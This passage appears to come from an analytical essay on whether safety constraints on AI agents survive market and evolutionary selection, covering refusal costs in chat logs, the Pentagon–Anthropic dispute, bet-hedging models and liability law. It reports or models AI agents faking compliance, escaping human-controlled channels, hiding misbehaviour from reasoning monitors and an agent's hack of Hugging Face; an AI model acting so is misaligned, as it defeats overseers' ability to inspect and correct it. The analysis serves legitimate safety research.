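In one of the refused *Encanto* conversations, m was 0.29 and the user left, which contributes −0.29. In the answered one, m was 0.37 and e was about 0.5, but that user also left. The prediction was too high, so the correction adds 0.37. The two predictions differ because Kireyev fitted the models on different parts of the data. Alone, this pair doesn't suggest that the refusal drove anyone away. The published estimate averages over all 36,410 conversations in that set.

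The method assumes that, among prompts with the same content and risk score, nothing else affects both the chance of a refusal and the chance that the user continues. Jailbreaks, which are prompts worded to trick a model into ignoring its rules, could violate this assumption. If the 1,024 numbers don't capture jailbreak wording that the AI detects, refusals will be more common among people who write jailbreaks, and those people may be unusually persistent. Kireyev calculated that, in six of the thirteen main sets of conversations, such a hidden factor would have to more than triple the odds of a refusal between matched prompts to overturn the result.

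### What users did next

Kireyev studied 15 models in two public collections of conversations, LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. Some models appear in more than one sample, so there are 19 combinations of model and sample, and 13 of them had enough data for a precise estimate. The estimates cover only prompts with some sign of risk. The "WildChat, risky" sample was chosen for such prompts, and "WildChat, general" contains those Kireyev kept from ordinary traffic.

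| Model | Conversations | Effect of a refusal on the chance of continuing (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | WildChat, risky | −17.4 | −28.3 to −6.5 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023) | WildChat, risky | −13.4 | −19.7 to −7.1 |
| Vicuna-33b | LMSYS | −11.9 | −16.0 to −7.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (January 2024) | WildChat, risky | −9.8 | −14.8 to −4.9 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, general | −7.6 | −12.6 to −2.7 |
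| Vicuna-13b | LMSYS | −7.1 | −12.7 to −1.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, risky | −4.9 | −11.5 to +1.8 |
| Koala-13b | LMSYS | −3.1 | −6.4 to +0.2 |
| GPT-4o | WildChat, risky | −2.9 | −4.4 to −1.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | WildChat, general | −1.0 | −2.4 to +0.4 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | WildChat, risky | −0.2 | −0.7 to +0.3 |
| Llama-13b (no safety training) | LMSYS | +0.3 | −1.2 to +1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | WildChat, risky | +8.2 | −5.9 to +22.2 |

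Seven estimates show a clear loss of between 3 and 17 points. The other six are compatible with no effect, but they differ in precision. The interval for GPT-4.1-mini is narrow enough to rule out a loss of even one point, while the interval for GPT-4o-mini on risky prompts is wide enough to include both no loss and a loss of 11 points from refusals.

People may have come to mind refusals less over time, since GPT-4.1-mini is also the newest model in the table, and the losses for the three GPT-4 versions fell from 17 to 13 to 10 points in order of release. But the intervals for those three versions overlap considerably, and the users changed along with the models. About 96% of the GPT-4.1-mini conversations came from users with more than one conversation in the sample, who may have known what to expect.

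The penalty for a refusal clearly depends on the users. The same version of GPT-4o lost 7.6 points for a refusal in ordinary traffic and 2.9 in the sample chosen for risky prompts. So even a perfect measurement of a model's selection coefficient on one website might not apply to another.

Continuing a conversation is also a poor sign of satisfaction. Users repeated or rephrased the request in 58% of their non-empty messages after a refusal, and tried a jailbreak or other pressure in another 20%. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 41% of the messages after a refusal were empty, which made the model try again and often produced the content it had just refused. That probably explains why refusals seemed to increase continuation with that model. In the other samples, the measured loss may understate how many people the refusals annoyed.

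The strictest models are largely missing from the main results. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky prompts, which left too few similar prompts that it had answered for comparison. Kireyev estimated its loss at 24.5 points but excluded it from the main results because the interval was wide, from 12.9 to 36.1. The method therefore works worst for the agents that might lose the most from their constraints.

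The logs run from April 2023 to July 2025, so they come from older models than those on sale now. Both websites gave free access and attracted enthusiasts and testers, who may react differently from paying customers. The results also cover only single conversations, and whether someone abandons a chat may not predict whether they return later or cancel a subscription.

### How often models refuse

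Refusals are now rare on ordinary material. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) asked models from OpenAI and DeepSeek to repeat Wikipedia text on 421 social issues, including gun policy and religion, and found refusal rates of 1.2% to 3.9% across models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every topic. Rates can also change without announcement, as when GPT-4.1 began refusing much more text about Israel in August 2025. A buyer who tests a model once may see a different refusal rate a few months later.

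In *Understanding Content Moderation in Large Language Models through Restricted Books*, Yu, Knox and Wang (2026) asked six models from six companies 17 questions about each of 400 books. Half of the books had drawn formal complaints in US schools or libraries. The models refused to discuss a book in only 30 of 40,800 answers, or 0.07%. Instead, they added warnings, which appeared 8 to 15 percentage points more often for the books with complaints. Warnings may also annoy some readers, but those readers still get an answer.

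Suppose a general assistant refuses 2% of conversations and each refusal lowers the chance that the user continues by 10 percentage points. The average chance of continuing then falls by 0.02 × 10, or 0.2 points. If 40% of conversations would otherwise have continued, close to the rate for answered prompts in Kireyev's GPT-4 Turbo data, the assistant loses 0.5% of them. The table shows the same calculation for other products, with this percentage as the selection coefficient.

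| Product | Conversations refused | Loss per refusal (points) | Average loss (points) | s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant (hypothetical) | 2% | 10 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| GPT-4o, general traffic | 3.6% | 7.6 | 0.28 | 0.007 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (November 2023), risky prompts only | 16.3% | 13.4 | 2.2 | 0.055 |
| Security assistant (hypothetical) | 30% | 10 | 3 | 0.075 |

Constrained agents would take about 440 generations to fall from 90% of the field to 50% at s = 0.005, but only 28 at s = 0.075. A company that sells to security researchers therefore has far more reason to loosen its refusals than one that sells a general assistant, even if each refusal harms both businesses equally.

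Cancelled accounts could change this calculation. Suppose a customer has 20 conversations a month with the general assistant and a generation lasts six months. At a refusal rate of 2%, the customer would get an average of 2.4 refusals per generation. If one refusal in a hundred led to a cancellation, the developer would lose about 2.4% of its customers per generation, almost five times the loss from unfinished conversations. The true figure would be lower if a few customers received most of the refusals, since each customer can cancel only once. The public logs do not show how many refusals lead to a cancellation.

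### Polite refusals and unwelcome caution

The penalty for a refusal depends on its wording, although these calculations assume it is always the same. When Kireyev divided GPT-4 Turbo's refusals by length, the model lost 16.6 points for short ones and 9.6 for long ones. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues asked 480 people to evaluate responses to potentially harmful requests. Partial compliance, in which the model gives general information but no actionable details, reduced negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. The user's actual reason for wanting the information made almost no difference to these reactions.

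Partial compliance seems to lower the alignment tax, but it also slightly weakens the constraint. General information about a dangerous subject may still help someone a little, and a model can reveal more than it should. The trade seems worthwhile for most requests, but it would be harder to justify for weapons that could kill thousands of people.

*When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied refusals that a model gives because it doesn't know the answer. Its 599 participants each saw 18 exchanges, with correct answers, false answers and, for most participants, refusals. People were most satisfied with correct answers, but they were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the correct ones.

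This is a bad sign for constrained agents, because a refusal to guess protects the user from a false belief. Nahar and colleagues also found no increase in people's trust in a cautious system's other answers. But the participants had little at stake, since the researchers had chosen the questions. Someone who had lost money by following a confident wrong answer might value a refusal more.

Explaining a refusal raised satisfaction when refusals were infrequent but not when they were frequent. If the same holds for safety refusals, each one may do more damage in a product that refuses often. Multiplying the number of refusals by a fixed loss per refusal would then understate the total loss for a product like the security assistant.

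### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the US Department of Defense objected to restrictions on Anthropic's model Claude that would have applied however politely the model refused. Its contract with Anthropic was worth up to $200 million. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* reports that Anthropic insisted on terms that ruled out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon held that it must be free to use any technology it buys for any lawful purpose.

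On 27 February, after negotiations broke down, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had historically kept for foreign adversaries. The designation required military contractors, suppliers and partners to cut their commercial ties with Anthropic. The company sued and warned that the designation could cost it billions of dollars in lost business and damage to its reputation, as Outlook Business reported in *Anthropic Wins Court Fight Against Pentagon Blacklisting Over AI Safety*.

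Judge Rita Lin, in San Francisco, issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March and ruled largely for Anthropic on 27 August. She called the designation "illegal and baseless" and found that the government had retaliated against the company for criticising it in public. She also found that the Pentagon had based its risk assessment on a misunderstanding of how the technology works, which Anthropic could have corrected if asked. Her ruling did not require the Pentagon to keep buying Anthropic's products, and a government lawyer said the Pentagon intended to finish phasing them out by 30 September.

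On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case about a designation under a different rule. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but held that the case depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in their work for the department, but the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the federal government. Anthropic said it was considering all options, including further review.

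The restrictions mainly protect people outside the transaction, which may explain why the Pentagon, as the buyer, placed little value on them. Anthropic also argued that current models are too unreliable for autonomous weapons, which would give the Pentagon its own reason to want the limit, but the Pentagon evidently preferred to make that judgement itself.

The appeals court's reasoning suggests that restrictions can also lose sales in a way that benchmarks and refusal rates would not measure. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform tasks the department considered authorised and necessary. A buyer with this fear may reject a constrained agent even for work the agent would do, because the seller has shown it is willing to impose limits.

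The loss depends heavily on how far a sanction reaches. For a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, a $200 million contract is at most 0.4% of a year's revenue. If contractors also leave and take $2 billion of business with them, the company loses another 4%. This loss counts as a negative value of A in the sum for s, because the constrained seller's rivals avoid it.

The two rulings also imply different outcomes for a company that had the same restrictions but said less in public. Lin found that the government punished Anthropic for its public statements, so such a company might have lost only the contract. The appeals court held that the restrictions could support a designation even if Anthropic had no bad motive. Other developers that sell to the Pentagon now have a reason to avoid such restrictions, whether or not they intend to criticise anyone.

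### What buyers would pay for a constraint

None of these studies tests whether businesses would pay for a safer model. A choice experiment could do so by showing purchasing managers pairs of products that differ in price, capability and restrictions. If half of them choose the constrained product when it costs 3% more and is otherwise identical, the typical manager values the constraint at about 3% of the price. The experiment might overstate this value, because the managers wouldn't be spending their own budgets. Real contracts would be better evidence, but a contract usually covers capability, support and legal terms together, so its price is hard to divide among them.

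Companies can much more easily measure what they lose from refusals. Kireyev estimates that an operator with about 30,000 risky conversations in its logs could apply the method for roughly $9 in labelling fees, plus a little computing. He acknowledges that someone could use the method to optimise a product for engagement by refusing fewer harmful requests.

Easy measurement of this kind could strengthen selection against constraints. A developer that couldn't tell which refusals drove users away might keep all of them. Once it can tell, it can start by removing the ones that lose the most users, whether or not they prevented harm. The logs would contain almost no information about G, the customers who chose the product because of its constraints. If a hospital signs up because an assistant protects its records, for example, that reason won't appear in a conversation about a refused prompt.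 A developer that relied on such logs would therefore count most of a constraint's drawbacks but few of its benefits.

### Why Anthropic's growth doesn't settle the question

Anthropic's revenue grew rapidly while the company kept its restrictions through the dispute. We can't infer the sign of s from this growth alone, because the company might have grown even faster without the restrictions.

Comparing Anthropic with OpenAI or Google doesn't isolate the effect of restrictions on buyers, because those companies' models also refuse requests and differ from Claude in programming ability, price and bundled products. A software company that chooses Claude because it writes better code isn't choosing it for Anthropic's position on autonomous weapons. Most customers will never ask for anything that Anthropic withheld from the Pentagon, so their purchases are weak evidence of whether those restrictions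 attract or deter buyers.

The opposite inference would be just as poor. If Anthropic's revenue fell next year, the cause might be a better model from a rival.

A more informative test would change only one restriction. A developer could relax a refusal rule for a random half of its business accounts, tell every customer which rule applied to them, and compare renewals and spending a year later. Customers could then leave or spend less if they found their rule too strict or too loose. Kireyev points out that experiments with refusal policies raise ethical problems, because the developer must answer risky requests that it would otherwise refuse. A trial limited to harmless requests that merely sound dangerous would avoid most of the risk, but it would measure only the cost of mistaken refusals.

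## Why a costly constraint can be favoured when failures are shared

A trial that compares customers' spending a year later would miss any benefit that appears only when something goes badly wrong. That benefit is part of A, the term in the sum for s that covers the value of the penalties and failures a constrained agent avoids. A enters the sum as an average, which works when failures affect a few copies at a time. But copies of one model share weights and data centres, so a single flaw or court order can stop all of them in the same week. Protection against such an event can be worth more than its average saving, so a constraint that provides it may spread even though it puts agents at a disadvantage in every generation without such an event.

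### Why averages mislead

Suppose an unconstrained lineage grows by 50% in an ordinary generation, but one generation in twenty brings a failure that destroys 95% of it. A constraint lowers the growth factor in ordinary generations by 10%, from 1.5 to 1.35, but a failure destroys only half of the constrained lineage. The average growth factor is 1.43 for the unconstrained lineage and 1.31 for the constrained one, so the constraint looks like a handicap of about 8%.

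Over twenty generations with one failure, the nineteen ordinary generations reduce the constrained lineage to 0.9^19, or 13.5%, of its original size relative to its rival. In the failure, it keeps ten times as large a fraction of its copies as its rival does. If the two started out equal, the constrained lineage ends up 35% larger.

The simple average misleads because growth multiplies from one generation to the next. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so the average logarithm of the growth factor determines which lineage wins in the long run. If p is the probability of a failure, that average is

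(1 − p) × ln(ordinary growth factor) + p × ln(growth factor in a failure).

The average logarithm of the growth factor is 0.235 for the unconstrained lineage and 0.250 for the constrained one. The constrained lineage therefore grows about 1.5% more per generation, so s is about −0.015. If each copy instead had an independent 5% chance of failing in every generation, both lineages would grow at their simple averages, and s would be 1 − 1.31/1.43, or about 0.084. The constraint reduces growth and protects against failure by the same amounts in both cases, so the sign of s depends on whether the copies fail together.

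In biology, bet-hedging means accepting lower average growth in exchange for higher long-run growth. *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* traces the idea to annual plants that leave some seeds ungerminated, and notes that it closely resembles John Kelly's mathematics of gambling. Schreiber (2015), in *Unifying Within- and Between-Generation Bet-Hedging Theories*, credits the biologist John Gillespie with showing why the timing of bad luck matters. When luck varies mainly among individuals in the same generation, selection for steadier reproduction weakens in proportion to population size, so it would be negligible for a model with millions of copies.

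*Non-genetic variability* (2020) gives a common approximation of the long-run growth rate, which is the logarithm of average growth minus half the variance of growth divided by the squared average. It works well for small fluctuations but badly for rare disasters. For the unconstrained lineage above, it subtracts 0.025, but the correct amount is 0.12.

### Eighty copies on the task and twenty on the rule

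*Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) applies this reasoning to AI agents that must choose between completing a task and keeping a rule. For example, an assistant might have to decide whether to send a document to someone who may not be authorised to see it. In 80% of generations, only copies that complete the task leave successors, and in the other 20%, only copies that keep the rule do. All copies in a generation face the same condition, and none knows in advance which it will be.

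If a fraction f of the copies does the task and each successful copy leaves m successors, the lineage's average log growth is

ln m + 0.8 ln f + 0.2 ln(1 − f).

This is highest when f is 0.8. Each copy then succeeds 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2), while a copy that always does the task succeeds 80% of the time. But a lineage whose copies all do the task dies out in the first generation that rewards the rule. Even a 90–10 split, whose copies succeed 74% of the time, falls behind the 80–20 split by about 4% per generation.

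The result depends on how much of the risk the copies share. If all copies face the same outcome in only half of generations, and separate outcomes in the rest, the best proportion of copies doing the task rises to 88%. If they face the same outcome in only a tenth of generations, it rises to 97%. With no shared risk, every copy should do the task. Brennan and colleagues give a platform's policy as an example of shared risk, since one ruling applies to every copy, whereas separate customers judging their own copies create risks that average out. The hedge therefore matters for bans, recalls and infrastructure failures, but hardly at all for the scattered loss of customers annoyed by refusals.

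The failure also has to be nearly total for the rule to be favoured. If copies that break the rule keep 10% of their successors in a bad generation, the lineage grows fastest when 89% of copies put the task ahead of the rule. If they keep 20%, it grows fastest when every copy does so, even though the lineage then loses four fifths of its copies in one generation out of five.

Training can also remove the hedge, because an automated scorer often checks only whether an agent completed its task. Brennan and colleagues trained small neural networks on situations in which people never rewarded the task, showing them each situation about 139 times, and then moved them to a setting that always rewarded it. After 21 exposures per situation, a network that rehearsed its whole history broke the rule 12% of the time. Networks that trained only on the newest example broke it more than 97% of the time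 after three or four exposures. Whether large language models behave the same way is unknown.

### When people choose which copies to restore

The 80–20 example assumes that the rule is an advantage in some generations. Lo and Zhao explain how such an advantage might arise. In their model, an aligned copy uses a fraction c of its resources to provide a service to people, such as public health work, while an unconstrained copy uses everything for growth. The aligned share, f, is the fraction of a single lineage's copies that are aligned, whereas x is the fraction of constrained agents in the whole population.

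In each generation, a shock hits all copies at once with probability *p*. People restore an aligned copy with probability *q* and an unconstrained one with probability 1 − *q*, so *q* measures how accurately they target their help. A copy gets *h* successors if people restore it, and every copy gets *a* successors from its lineage's own backups.

| Copy | Average successors in a normal generation | Average successors after a shock |
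|---|---|---|
| Aligned | m(1 − c) | qh + a |
| Unconstrained | m | (1 − q)h + a |

If people help only after shocks, the aligned share with the highest long-run growth is

f* = p/c − (1 − p)(1 − q)/(2q − 1) − (1 − p)(a/h)/(2q − 1),

for q above 0.5. If the formula gives a negative number, the best share is zero, and if it gives more than 1, the best share is 1.

Lo and Zhao call p/c the hedge. It is larger when shocks are frequent and the alignment tax is small. They call the next term leakage because it represents help that reaches unconstrained copies by mistake. The last term is substitution, since a lineage that can restore itself needs less help from people.

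The table works through the formula for a 2% chance of a shock in each generation and a 10% cost of alignment.

| Targeting accuracy q | Own restoration compared with people's (a/h) | Hedge | Leakage | Substitution | Best aligned share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| 0.95 | 0 | 20% | 5.4% | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0.95 | 0.1 | 20% | 5.4% | 10.9% | 3.7% |
| 0.85 | 0 | 20% | 21% | 0 | 0 |

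So aligned behaviour with a 10% fitness disadvantage can survive competition without any reward in normal times, but only in at most one copy out of five. A lineage whose copies were all aligned would lose about 5% per generation to one with the best mixture, even if people targeted their help perfectly. One aligned copy in five may still do a lot of good if the behaviour is a service such as public health work, but a constraint such as not attacking outside systems hardly restrains a lineage when four copies out of five ignore it.

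Targeting also has to be accurate, because with these numbers selection favours no alignment at all if q is below about 0.855. Today the people who restart a stopped model are mostly its developer's own engineers, who have a reason to restore whatever earns the most. That may favour aligned copies when the constraint protects customers, but when it protects strangers, q could be close to 0.5 unless someone outside the company helps decide what is restored.

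### Rewards that cover the cost

People can also reward aligned copies in normal times. Let B be the reward, as a fraction of an unconstrained copy's normal growth. Aligned copies receive it with probability q and unconstrained copies with probability 1 − q, so the average advantage of being aligned is (2q − 1)B. Lo and Zhao show that selection favours a fully aligned lineage when

(2q − 1)B ≥ c.

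With c = 0.10 and q = 0.95, B must be at least 0.11. Aligned copies then do at least as well as unconstrained ones in normal generations and better after a shock, so a lineage gains nothing by mixing the two. Lo and Zhao compare this condition to Hamilton's rule in biology, which says that helping a relative spreads when the benefit times the relatedness of the two exceeds the helper's cost.

The condition resembles a customer paying extra for an agent that never deletes files. It can hold without a disaster, but only if people can tell which copies are aligned. If they can't, q is 0.5 and both kinds of copy receive the reward equally often, so no reward is large enough to favour the aligned copies.

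For the same reason, benefits that reach every lineage, such as extra data centres built by a healthier population, never favour alignment. They work like a reward with q = 0.5, and only the aligned copies bear c.

### How the protection can disappear

The hedge works only while a lineage needs people's help, and AI systems that can repair themselves need less of it. With perfect targeting and the numbers above, alignment disappears once a lineage's own capacity to recover reaches about 20% of what people provide. At q = 0.95, it disappears at about 13%.

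If a lineage has to use its own resources to recover, selection switches abruptly from favouring alignment to favouring its loss. At q = 0.95, a lineage that gives up 1% of its normal growth to alignment can make 10% of its copies aligned, which gives it extra restoration equal to 9% of h. If putting the same 1% into backup servers and automatic repair would provide more restoration, selection favours dropping alignment entirely and relying on those systems instead of people for recovery.

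Growth in the AI population can have the same effect without any new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of copies, each copy's expected help shrinks as the population grows. If a lineage's own capacity starts at 1% of people's and q is still 0.95, the best aligned share is 13.5% at first. It falls to 3.7% after the AI population grows tenfold, and to zero after about thirteenfold growth. If lineages can keep growing without human help, the loss is permanent. Otherwise, shocks eventually shrink the population and can make alignment worthwhile again.

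Dilution depends on the kind of help people give. A team that repairs machines one at a time can be overwhelmed, but a software patch can fix every copy at once. Lo and Zhao assume the second kind of help elsewhere in their paper, and under that assumption a larger AI population does not weaken the incentive.

People may also stop targeting their help. Targeting requires someone to spend time and money examining what each AI system did before deciding whether to restore it, but the resulting alignment may benefit everyone. Targeting is then a public good, and people who skip the work do better than those who do it. In Lo and Zhao's model, if the benefits are shared equally, careful targeters eventually disappear, and so does alignment.

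Targeting can survive if enough people do it and they keep some of the benefit for themselves. Suppose careful people are right 95% of the time and everyone else restores copies at random. With p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-restoration, more than 79% of people have to be careful before selection favours any alignment. Below that level, a careful person bears the burden of the examination and gets nothing back.

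The model treats targeting as an inherited human trait that spreads over generations of 25 to 30 years. Companies could abandon targeting much faster, for instance by cutting an audit from next year's budget. They could also share the work in ways the model leaves out. If one trusted body examined each system and published the results, thousands of buyers could target accurately without repeating the examination.

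### Copies that act together

The mixture requires copies of the same model to behave differently. Lo and Zhao assume that each copy chooses independently, which is doubtful for copies with identical weights and instructions. If a model is trained to refuse a request, all its copies will usually refuse it.

The paper also covers the opposite extreme, in which all copies of a lineage make the same choice in each generation. A lineage then can't hedge by dividing its copies between aligned and unaligned, so selection favours either full alignment or none. For p = 0.02, c = 0.10 and no self-restoration, it favours full alignment only if q is at least 0.994. At q = 0.95, the aligned share is zero, compared with 14.6% if copies chose independently.

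A developer could create the mixture deliberately by selling a strict version of its model and a permissive one. But if a scandal over the permissive version led a government to ban both, the strict version would offer no protection.

### Shorter generations and long waits

Both p and c are measured per generation, so the result depends on how long a generation lasts. Suppose generations last a year and a shock comes about once in fifty years, so p = 0.02. If generations shorten to three months, p falls to about 0.005. If alignment still reduces each generation's growth by 10%, the hedge shrinks from 20% to 5%. If that reduction shrinks along with the generation, to about 2.6%, the hedge stays near 19%. The hedge could therefore weaken considerably if AI development speeds up while shocks stay equally rare.

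Selection may also take too long to matter. At p = 0.02, there is a 36% chance that fifty generations pass without a shock. During that time, a lineage with 20% aligned copies loses 2% per generation to an unconstrained rival, and its managers may drop the hedge long before a shock makes it useful. *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios* similarly argues that in a finite population of organisms, selection may be too weak to produce the best hedge against a rare event. Developers can at least use foresight to prepare for a failure they have never experienced.

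Lo and Zhao simulated three populations that started out mostly aligned because people had rewarded aligned copies and penalised the others. After the rewards and penalties ended, the populations took a median of 600 to 2,200 generations to approach the aligned shares that selection favoured, between 20% and 48%. With three-month generations, that is 150 to 550 years. Over the first fifty generations, the average aligned share stayed at or above 87%. Slow selection gives people time to respond when a constraint loses its advantage, but a hedge may also take centuries to become common.

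The lineage with the highest average log growth is not always the most likely to survive, even over long periods. Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025), in *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, simulated populations that began with 100 individuals. Populations with the same long-run growth rate had different chances of surviving 100 generations, and the best way to divide offspring between a safe habitat and a risky one depended on the number of generations counted. A company that needs to survive the next five years might therefore choose a different mix of safe and risky options from the one that grows fastest over a century.

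### Numbers without data

Lo and Zhao had no record of shared failures from which to estimate p, so instead of fitting their model to data, they drew 400,000 combinations of values from ranges they chose for illustration. They varied p from 0.1% to 5% and c from 2% to 50%, with no self-restoration and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of the combinations, but it favoured enough to keep the human population from eventually declining in only 2.4%, under their assumptions about how AI affects people.

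These percentages depend on the chosen ranges, so they are not probabilities and are more useful for comparing remedies. When Lo and Zhao limited the sample to highly accurate targeting, the proportion with some alignment rose from 7.9% to 48.5%. When they instead added a normal-time reward of 20%, the proportion with enough alignment rose from 2.4% to 36.4%. Giving lineages a tenth of the capacity that people have to restore them eliminated alignment in 95% of the original combinations.

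The pauses of 2026 come closest to an observed shock, because people stopped many agents at once and then decided which work could resume. But those agents' lineages survived, whereas in the model, copies that nobody restores leave no successors unless the lineage can restore itself. To estimate p, researchers would need a record of failures severe enough to end a model family, including how many copies each failure destroyed and who decided which to restore.

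## Regulation and liability as a charge on unconstrained agents

A shared failure may not come for decades, but a government can penalise unconstrained agents in every generation. The penalty raises A, the value of the losses that constrained agents avoid. Suppose inspectors catch every agent that breaks a constraint and take away a fraction π of its fitness. An unconstrained agent's fitness falls from 1 to 1 − π, while a constrained agent's is 1 − c. In this simplest case, as Lo and Zhao note, constrained agents gain ground when

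π > c.

If inspectors catch only a fraction d of unconstrained agents, the average loss is dπ, and the condition becomes

dπ > c.

At the earlier middle estimate of c, 0.06, a penalty above 0.12 is enough if inspectors catch half of the unconstrained agents. If they catch a tenth, the penalty has to exceed 0.6. If they catch one in twenty, no penalty is enough, because even shutting down every agent they catch removes only 5% of the unconstrained agents, which is less than c.

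The last result changes when one sanction, such as a ban, hits a whole lineage at once, because large losses then weigh more heavily, as they do in shared failures. If a ban has a 5% chance of occurring in each generation, it outweighs a c of 0.06 when it removes more than about 71% of the lineage's fitness.

### When inspectors make mistakes

Lo and Zhao add two complications. Inspectors misjudge a fraction ε of agents, so they punish some constrained agents and let some unconstrained ones go. Agents can also avoid penalties without keeping the constraint. Some pay a cost c_D to appear compliant, and others pay a cost c_E to spread outside the channels that people control. Constrained agents outgrow all the others only when

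c / (1 − 2ε + cε) < π < (the smaller of c_D and c_E, minus c) / (ε(1 − c)).

With c = 0.10, ε = 0.10, c_D = 0.15 and c_E = 0.20, the penalty has to be between about 0.12 and 0.56. The table gives each type's fitness at three penalties, relative to an unpenalised, unconstrained agent.

| Penalty π | Unconstrained | Constrained | Only appears compliant | Escapes control | Fastest-growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
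| 0.1 | 0.910 | 0.891 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Unconstrained |
| 0.3 | 0.730 | 0.873 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Constrained |
| 0.9 | 0.190 | 0.819 | 0.850 | 0.800 | Only appears compliant |

The lower limit on the penalty is above c because one in ten unconstrained agents escapes the penalty and one in ten constrained agents receives it by mistake. There is an upper limit because mistaken punishment hurts constrained agents more as the penalty grows, while agents that fake compliance are never penalized. At a penalty of 0.56, mistaken punishment cancels the advantage that constrained agents had over the fakers.

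Some experimental evidence supports this. Lo and Zhao cite a study in which researchers penalised reasoning models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour and continued it.

Better inspection widens the range of penalties that favour constrained agents. Even the harshest penalty would favour them if the error rate fell to 5%, or if the disadvantage from faking compliance were 0.19 instead of 0.15. No penalty would favour them if the error rate rose above about 27%.

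The upper limit also depends on the assumption that inspectors never catch a faker. If they caught even one in twenty, the limit in this example would disappear. The model also uses the same error rate for missing offenders and punishing innocent parties, whereas courts tend to miss many offenders and punish few innocent parties. If 50% of unconstrained agents escape punishment and 1% of constrained agents are punished by mistake, the penalty must exceed about 0.20 but has no upper limit. Weak enforcement therefore seems a more likely problem for AI law than excessive punishment, though penalties could still reward fakers wherever nobody investigates agents further after they pass a test.

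### Making the seller pay for a stranger's loss

The agent in the earlier example does an average of 5 cents of damage per task to strangers' servers, which a 3-cent constraint would prevent. Liability law can make the developer pay for that damage. Under strict liability, the developer pays whenever its agent causes the harm, however careful the developer was. Without the constraint, the developer then expects to lose 5 cents per task, so it prefers to spend the 3 cents.

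Under negligence, the developer pays only if the victim proves that the developer failed to take reasonable care. If courts knew what every precaution costs and prevents, they would consider it careless to skip a 3-cent precaution that prevents 5 cents of harm, and the developer would install it under either rule. But if victims can prove carelessness in only half of all cases, the developer expects to pay 2.5 cents in damages, which is less than the precaution costs, so it skips the precaution.

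An AI developer's negligence may be very hard to prove. Weil, in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI's hack of Hugging Face?*, compares the incident with a hack by a human employee. US law would hold OpenAI liable for its employee even if it had hired and trained that person carefully. The law has no such rule for AI agents, so Hugging Face would have to show that OpenAI or its staff were negligent. Even developers can't verify whether a model is aligned, which makes it hard to say what reasonable care requires, and the developer holds most of the evidence.

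Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, thinks OpenAI's precautions were not obviously careless. He would apply the strict liability that courts already use for blasting and for keeping wild animals, which stay dangerous even when people take care. In *Advanced AI Is Ultrahazardous. Let's Treat It That Way*, Porcaro (2026) makes the same case and points out that judges would no longer have to interpret the latest research to decide what a responsible developer does.

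Negligence claims may become easier to prove as incidents accumulate. The law professor Ryan Calo told AFP that showing a developer could have anticipated a cyberattack by its AI "shouldn't be so hard now that it's begun to happen" (*When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?*, The Straits Times). Hugging Face's head said in July that the company would not sue for the time being. *Anthropic Flags AI Agent Liability Risks as OpenAI Faces Hacking Lawsuit* (Kovacs, 2026) reported that by the end of September, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over its agents' attacks and Anthropic was warning that liability for autonomous AI was still legally unsettled.

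Even under strict liability, a victim has to show whose agent did the damage. Hugging Face reconstructed more than 17,000 events from the intrusion but did not identify the model behind them. It learned which model was responsible only when OpenAI came forward, five days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. In the server example, if victims can identify the developer less than 60% of the time, the developer's expected payment falls below 3 cents and the constraint again becomes less common.

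Kahn (2026) warns in *Strict liability is gaining traction as an idea for forcing AI companies* that strict liability could also curtail open-source AI and push AI companies into their customers' lines of business. The first worry is plausible because a developer that gives its model away earns nothing from each use to cover the harm some users do.

### Losses too large to pay

Liability deters too little when the harm exceeds everything a developer owns. Suppose a developer worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the developer can lose at most $10 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. A $100 million precaution that halved the risk would save the public an average of $500 million a year, but it would save the developer only $5 million a year, so the developer would probably refuse.

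Weil suggests requiring developers to carry liability insurance. He would require this once a developer uses a model internally, or even earlier, because the Hugging Face attack came from a test and most AI rules apply only to released products. He would also require more insurance for models with more dangerous capabilities, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic AI Risk*.

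Insurance could strengthen selection for constraints by turning a rare loss into a regular premium. If an insurer charges unconstrained developers an extra 2% of revenue each year, that offsets a 2% alignment tax whether or not an accident happens. This only works if the insurer can tell the two kinds of developer apart, because a uniform premium gives constrained developers no advantage.

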